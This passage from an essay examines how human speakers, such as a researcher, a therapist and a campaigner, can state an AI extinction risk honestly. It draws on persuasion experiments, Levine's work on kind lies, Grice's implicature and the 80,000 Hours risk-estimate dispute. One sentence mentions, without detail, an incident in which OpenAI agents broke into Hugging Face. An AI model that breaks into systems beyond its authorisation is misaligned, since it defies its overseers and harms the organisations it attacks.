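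Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read good news about AI's effect on the environment, bad news, or nothing. They also varied whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. People rated AI's likely effect on a scale from –100 to 100. Bad news from a scientist lowered the rating by about 28 points, and bad news from a journalist lowered it by about 30. Good news from either source raised it by about 20 points. But the journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so readers had little reason to treat the two differently.

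*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a similar result with over 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policies moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether they were labeled as written by an AI or by a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, so doubt about authorship doesn't explain why the labels made no difference.

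Nobody seems to have run the most relevant experiment, which would give everyone the same warning about extinction but tell half of them that the speaker is a scientist and half that she is a campaigner. The nearest evidence from 2026 comes from focus groups that used dials to record their reactions to messages about AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a July script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In August the company replaced the three names with the story of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and the new script was much more persuasive.

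The company had also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the speakers. It still suggests that a campaigner can sometimes avoid the problem of trust by describing an incident that listeners can look up.

The conservatives may not have been discounting too much, either. How far an executive's warning should move a listener depends on what he thinks she gains from it. Suppose the man who started at 30% thinks that executives hate to frighten their customers, so that one would issue a warning half the time if the risk were high and only 2% of the time if it were low. Her warning should then raise his estimate to 91%. But he may instead agree with *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) that such warnings can advertise how powerful the technology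 is. If he thinks she would issue one 90% of the time when the risk is high and 80% of the time when it is low, her warning should raise his estimate only to 33%.

Other cynics say that the companies want to distract people from present harms or persuade governments to ban their smaller competitors. Alexander lists these theories and rejects them all. Someone who hasn't followed the argument can know who the executive is without knowing how much to discount what she says.

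The audience at the Harvard event on AI risk in March 2026 would have known the speaker's position, because the discussion centred on Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, reports that 89 people gave estimates of the risk both before and after the event, and that their median estimate afterwards was 70%. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

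These newcomers may have discounted Soares's claims too little, since they were least able to tell what he had left out. They may also have heard good arguments for the first time and responded sensibly. The evening included a two-sided conversation, so they didn't hear only his case. A second audience that heard the same arguments from a neutral scientist would help separate these explanations.

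Ordinary audiences may be harder to persuade. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. It compared themes, not speakers, so it can't show whether people distrusted the messenger or found the message hard to believe.

### When people approve of a lie

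The listeners discussed so far wanted the truth and had trouble getting it. The therapist's Saturday client may prefer comfort, and many people would say the therapist is allowed to offer it.

In *Community standards of deception* (2022), the behavioural scientist Emma Levine found that people tend to think a lie is ethical when it prevents unnecessary harm. Harm is unnecessary, in her sense, when the truth would hurt the listener without helping him to learn, grow or change anything. In one of her scenarios, described by her business school, Chicago Booth, a manager has a list of employees to lay off within a month, and one of them drops in on a Friday afternoon to ask how the company's reorganisation is going. Just under 23% of participants said it was acceptable for the manager to lie. When they learned that the employee was getting married the next day, 52% said so.

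Levine identified eight situations in which most people accepted lying. They include lying to someone who is emotionally fragile, near death or likely to be confused by the truth, and lying about something the listener can't control. Participants' views differed little whether they imagined themselves as the liar, the person lied to or an onlooker. That is unusual, since Levine says much research finds would-be liars more tolerant of lies than the people being lied to. One participant wrote that if a careless driver killed her dog, she would rather hear that it had died peacefully in its sleep.

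People also approve of kind lies outside those eight situations. Levine's *Are liars ethical?* reports three studies in which participants judged people who lied to help someone else to be more moral than people who told the truth.

The frightened client seems to fit at least two of Levine's situations, because he is fragile and can't control what AI companies do. Most people might therefore forgive a therapist who told him, "Of course we're not going to die." But if he is deciding whether to cash in his pension, the truth is useful to him, and the lie is much harder to defend by the same standard.

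Levine says that a kind lie can make the listener more confident that the liar cares about him, but always makes him less likely to believe what she says. A therapist might still be able to do her job if her client believed her somewhat less, though she needs him to believe her when she explains his treatment. A scientist can hardly do her job without being believed, because the committee invited her for her information rather than her kindness.

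### What public approval can settle

Levine's results are good evidence of what people want and expect, and expectations affect whether a statement deceives anyone. Suppose everybody knew that therapists said "of course not" to every frightened client, whatever they thought. A client who heard it wouldn't be misled, but he would have no reason to feel reassured about AI either, because the therapist would say the same thing whether the risk was high or low. The answer could lower a client's estimate of the risk only if he didn't know about the custom, and in that case it would deceive him.

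A majority also can't consent on behalf of the client. Almost half the participants didn't endorse the lie even on the eve of the wedding, and the bridegroom might have agreed with them. Fehige and Wessels, in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, point out that people can want to avoid false beliefs for its own sake. If getting what one wants is part of a good life, a false belief harms such a person directly, even if he never finds out. The woman with the dog apparently has no such desire about how it died. A therapist can find out whether her client wants to avoid false beliefs about the end of the world by asking him, but not from a survey.

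Levine's participants also knew who was going to lose his job and when, so they could judge how useful the truth would be to him. A therapist lacks this advantage because she doesn't know whether AI will kill her client, or how he would spend the years before then if he thought it might.

A large majority can be wrong about when to lie, as the American doctors who once hid cancer from their patients probably were. But even if we accept Levine's standard as a moral rule, it doesn't justify exaggerating the risk to Monday's committee, because the members can act on the truth and a false figure could lead them to pass the wrong law.

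## When does a change of emphasis misrepresent what the speaker believes?

The researcher would have to give Monday's committee a false figure to exaggerate the danger, but she could play it down without saying anything false. She puts the chance of human extinction by AI at 15%, so she could truthfully tell the members that she can't rule it out. But that wording would probably mislead them into thinking she put the chance at 1% or less.

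### What a weak statement implies

Geurts's *Quantity Implicatures* quotes an early account of how this happens. John Stuart Mill observed in 1865 that someone who says "I saw some of your children to-day" leads the parent to think she didn't see all of them. "Some" doesn't mean "not all", but the parent reasons that if the speaker had seen them all, she would probably have said so. Mill added that this works only if the parent supposes the speaker knew whether she had seen them all.

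In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) built a general theory on the same idea. People in a conversation usually cooperate, so listeners expect a speaker to be "as informative as is required" for the purpose at hand, and not to say things she disbelieves or has no evidence for. When she tells them less than they need, they look for an explanation that fits those expectations. In one of Grice's examples, a man planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France". He concludes that the speaker doesn't know which town.

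People may make similar guesses when they hear a vague warning about AI. Someone who hears the researcher say "there is some risk" may wrongly conclude that she thinks the risk is low or that she has no estimate.

Grice also distinguishes a speaker who quietly gives too little information, and so may mislead, from one who openly declines to give it, for instance by saying her lips are sealed. A therapist who tells her client that she doesn't make predictions about AI is openly declining. If she instead answers his question with "People have always worried about the end of the world", her answer is true, but he will probably take it as a no.

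Deliberate understatement works differently because the listener already knows the facts. In Grice's example, someone says of a man known to have broken up all the furniture, "He was a little intoxicated." Colleagues who know the researcher's estimate would hear "a small theoretical risk" as the same kind of dry joke, but the committee doesn't know it and would take the phrase literally.

### How a job changes the implication

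How much information a conversation requires depends on its purpose, so a speaker's job affects what her omissions imply. Grice imagines a teacher who writes a reference for a pupil applying for a philosophy post and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. The reader infers that the pupil is no good at philosophy, because the teacher must know how good he is and must realise that the reader wants to know. If the pupil's landlord had written the same letter, the reader would have inferred nothing about philosophy. Similarly, a scientist who talks only about deepfakes at a hearing on extinction implies that extinction doesn't worry her much, but a therapist doesn't imply this by spending an hour on her client's sleep.

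People expect a campaigner to put her case as strongly as she honestly can, so they infer little when she leaves out good news. But if she makes a mild claim, they will assume she believes nothing stronger, and some will discount even that because she is a campaigner. A campaigner who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50% but tells officials only that AI "might cause serious accidents" may therefore mislead them more than a civil servant who used the same words.

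In *Assertion*, Goldberg (2015) also uses Grice's idea of cooperation to support his view that mutual belief sets how much evidence an assertion needs. Mutual belief matters for omissions too. The researcher can excuse a one-sided speech only if the crowd expects one-sidedness, and she and the crowd can each count on the other to know this. Her private assumption that the crowd will allow for it is not enough.

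Hinchman (2013), in *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge*, thinks a speaker should help the listener reach a belief that is supported well enough for the listener's situation, which may differ from the speaker's. He imagines Sheila, who is allergic to nuts, sharing a muffin with Aaron, who merely dislikes them. Aaron asks whether the muffin contains nuts. Sheila thinks this very unlikely, but the subway doors are closing and she has no time to explain, so she tells him it doesn't. She wouldn't rely on that herself, since a mistake could put her in hospital. In another case, Siegfried happily gossips that Ann's husband is having an affair but doesn't feel entitled to tell Ann, because she has far more at stake.

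Hinchman's speaker responds to what the listener needs in order to form a sound belief. Comfort is a different need, so it doesn't justify a therapist telling a client who only wants to sleep, "AI won't kill us." The client is more like Ann than like Aaron, because he has as much at stake as anyone and may be about to cash in his pension.

### The 80,000 Hours estimate

A dispute about 80,000 Hours, a website that advises people who want to do good with their careers, shows how hard it can be to say whose view a low estimate of risk misrepresents. In *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, Wiblin (2017) recommended AI safety to the site's readers as one of the most pressing problems they could work on. He put the risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within a hundred years at 1% to 10%.

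In the spring of 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) complained about 80,000 Hours' range on an online forum. He was responding to Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Bensinger believed that in 2017 at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, would have put the risk from a failure to solve the technical problems of AI safety alone above 10%. If he was right, 80,000 Hours had published a range that excluded most of these specialists' estimates without telling readers that it disagreed with them.

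Bensinger thought this was part of a pattern. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation funded much of the field, had written that there was "at least" a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Someone who believed the chance was 60% could also write that, but Bensinger expected readers to focus on the 10%. He allowed that each decision to sound moderate might seem reasonable at the time, but said that together they produced "a very skewed group awareness of reality".

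The 2017 page partly supports him. Wiblin gave the range in a table of scores, without saying how far researchers' own estimates differed. He listed some of the people 80,000 Hours had consulted, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's Nate Soares, and said that it mostly agreed "with those who are more worried". A reader could easily conclude that the more worried experts put the risk near 10%. The page was also meant to recruit people to the field, which gave the reader another reason to treat 10% as the ceiling. But Wiblin also explained several arguments against worrying, and admitted that 80,000 Hours wasn't the best qualified to judge.

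Nothing in the dispute shows that anyone at 80,000 Hours privately believed a higher number. As far as anyone can tell, "we estimate" was sincere, and readers who took the range as the organisation's opinion understood it correctly, though they may have misjudged what the specialists thought.

Carlsmith replied that his evidence suggested most safety researchers outside MIRI were less pessimistic than Bensinger supposed. He also pointed out that people who already fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety, and that raising a number out of caution misleads readers just as lowering it does. Another participant argued that 80,000 Hours could adjust for that self-selection and settle on a lower figure than the specialists without thinking them foolish. This participant also sympathized with the view that it should have told readers so.

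Bensinger then tested his claim and published the results in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Of the 19 researchers who named one of his five organisations, 11 gave more than 10% on the question closest to his claim. That is 58%, well short of 80%. He wrote that opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but that the result also cast some doubt on his claim, which he should have hedged more.

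The median answer to that question among all respondents was 20%. Comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Existential risk from AI survey results* describe another survey from the same period, which had 75 respondents, a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Bensinger noted that its multiple-choice form offered fourteen answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. His own respondents may have been biased toward higher answers, because some of them knew his views. Neither survey can show what researchers thought four years earlier. But in both, many specialists gave answers above Wiblin's range, and he could have acknowledged in one sentence that some estimates might be higher.

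80,000 Hours later added such a sentence. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Hilton (2022) gave an overall guess of around 10% and said that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%. The current profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, reports that reviewers of Carlsmith's argument gave figures from 0.00002% to more than 77%. It says "We feel very uncertain" and gives no number of its own. Readers now learn much more about the disagreement but less about what 80,000 Hours thinks.

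### Four tests

The most direct way to check a statement is to ask what credence a reasonable listener who knew the speaker's job would attribute to her. She has misrepresented her real credence if the difference between the two could change what the listener does. If a researcher puts the risk at 10%, and a legislator would support a ban at 10% but not at 1%, she badly misleads him by sounding as if she believes 1%. Sounding as if she believes 20% matters little, because he would support the ban either way. The test also shouldn't assume that the listener fully corrects for the speaker's interests, because experiments suggest that people who know those interests still discount what she says too little.

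The 80,000 Hours case shows that this test is not enough on its own. Readers correctly understood how confident the organisation was, but could still come away with a false idea of what specialists believed. A speaker who passes the test has been candid about her own view but may not have been candid about the subject.

Another useful test is whether the speaker would give her real view if somebody asked for it directly. A campaigner who means to dodge the question fails this test. But so does a therapist who openly declines to make predictions, even though she has misrepresented nothing. An open refusal should therefore count as a pass, as a truthful answer does.

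Even then, a speaker can pass the test too easily. If the researcher tells her class that extinction is "a small theoretical risk", she may be willing to say "15%" to any pupil who asks. But none of them is likely to ask, because her phrase suggests there is nothing worth asking about.

A more searching test is whether the speaker could explain her emphasis to her listeners without defeating its purpose. A teacher who withholds her own estimate can tell pupils that she wants them to think for themselves, and withholding it will still serve that purpose. Bensinger observed that people who give low numbers sound like sober scientists, while people who give high ones sound like cranks. A witness who calls extinction "a small theoretical risk" for that reason can't explain her choice to the committee, because the members would then realise that she is more worried than she sounds.

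Whether a speaker could announce the reason for a change of emphasis doesn't reliably show whether the change misleads. A therapist might ask a client about his daughter's birthday to take his mind off AI for ten minutes. Announcing the reason would remind him of AI, but she hasn't misled him. Other speakers mislead without having a reason to hide. One commenter on Bensinger's survey reported noticing, after two conversations with people who seemed likely to be put off by high estimates of how soon transformative AI would arrive, that they had unintentionally given much lower figures than usual.

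Finally, an omission matters more when the listener relies on the speaker for the part she left out. Most readers of a careers website had no other way to learn what AI safety researchers believed, so the omission mattered to them. It would have mattered less to Carlsmith, who could ask the researchers himself.

Reliance isn't necessary for misrepresentation, though. If a stranger on a train asks the researcher about her work and she calls extinction "a small theoretical risk", he will believe something false about her, even if he never thinks about AI again. Reliance isn't sufficient either, since a reporter may depend entirely on an engineer who openly refuses to discuss a test, and that refusal doesn't misrepresent what the engineer believes. Reliance is a better guide to how much a speaker ought to volunteer and how serious an omission is.

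When the four tests disagree, the attributed credence should decide whether the speaker has misrepresented her belief, because only that test concerns what her listeners think she believes. Her willingness to answer questions and explain her choices is evidence of whether she meant to mislead them. Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour would call some of these cases lying, but the tests work whether or not we use that word.

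### Twelve ways to voice a 15% credence

The researcher could say any of the following during her week. She could defend most of the sentences in the last column as literally true.

| Setting | Acceptable | Doubtful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | "My own estimate is about 15%, and other researchers' run from almost zero to almost certain." | "I'd put the chance of extinction at 5% or more." | "Extinction is a small theoretical risk." |
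| Rally | "We'll probably survive this, and 'probably' isn't good enough." | "AI could kill everyone you love." | "We are all going to die." |
| Class | "Some researchers say under 1% and some say over 50%, and I'll give you my number once you've written down yours." | "Some scientists are very worried, and others think the worry is overblown." | "We will solve this." |
| Therapy | "I expect you'll see her grow up, and I don't think you're silly to worry." | "You very probably will." | "Nobody has ever shown that AI could do that." |

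In the first sentence to the committee, she gives her credence, says it is hers and warns the members that others disagree. "5% or more" is true, and "or more" suggests her estimate might be higher. But members expect a witness to be as exact as she can, so many will guess that her estimate is 6% or 7%. She could correct that impression by adding, "I'm giving you the lowest figure I'd defend, because I think even that justifies this bill."

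The members would take "a small theoretical risk" to mean that she puts the chance of AI killing everyone at something like 1%, when she puts it at 15%, and they are relying on her to tell them if it is higher than that. She could defend each word, since 15% is well under half and no such catastrophe has happened. But nobody would call a 15% chance of a plane crash small, and "theoretical" suggests that the danger mainly interests theorists.

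When she says "We'll probably survive this" at the rally, people learn that she thinks survival is more likely than extinction. The rest of the sentence is a judgment about acceptable risk, which they can reject. "AI could kill everyone you love" is harder to judge. A careful listener will notice that she didn't say "will", but a frightened one may not, and "could" is consistent with a 2% chance as well as a 90% chance. The statement becomes acceptable if she also mentions that many of her colleagues are less worried.

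"We are all going to die" is literally true, but a crowd at a rally about AI will take it as a forecast. A researcher who says it there might defend it as hyperbole. Grice's example of hyperbole, "Every nice girl loves a sailor", deceives nobody because nobody supposes that the speaker means it. But some people who say that AI will kill us all do mean it. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's research scientists think that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be "an unprecedented catastrophe". One of them who expected companies to build such AI this decade could say "We are all going to die" in earnest. The crowd can't tell that the researcher is exaggerating and the MIRI scientist isn't.

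The scientist's acceptable sentence to the class describes the disagreement and openly postpones her own answer. The doubtful one, which she used on Thursday, hints at an even split, and its phrase "some scientists are very worried" also sounds as if she is talking about other people. Grice points out a similar implication in "X is meeting a woman this evening", which normally implies that the woman isn't X's wife. The pupils may not misunderstand the scientist in this way if the teacher has already introduced her as someone who studies AI catastrophe.

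"We will solve this" is a stronger claim than her 85% estimate of humanity's chance of survival supports. Part of that 85% covers cases where AI never becomes dangerous enough to need solving, or where companies give up trying to build it, so her credence that people will solve the problem must be lower than 85%. The pupils would hear near certainty. She could truthfully say "I hope we'll solve this, and a lot of people are trying." The original sentence would mislead less at the end of the rally, because a crowd would hear it mostly as a promise to keep trying, like a captain's "we will win" before a match. Pupils taking notes from a scientist have less reason to hear it that way.

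The therapist ought to refer clients who fear AI to someone else, but Saturday's client may ask about his daughter before she can. The sentence beginning "I expect you'll see her grow up" answers his question about the years he cares about, and the rest of it stops him from inferring that she finds his fear groundless. Her actual reply, "You very probably will", is just as true but lets him infer that. He has understood her well enough if he only wanted to know about the next dozen years, but if he goes on to plan for his old age, he has probably underestimated how worried she is about the rest of the century.

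Suppose a client asks his therapist whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and she answers, "Nobody has ever shown that AI could do that." Her answer is true, largely because the only conclusive demonstration would be the catastrophe itself. But he would take it to mean that she thinks AI can't do it. She also couldn't tell him that she chose those words because they sound like "no", since they would then stop comforting him.
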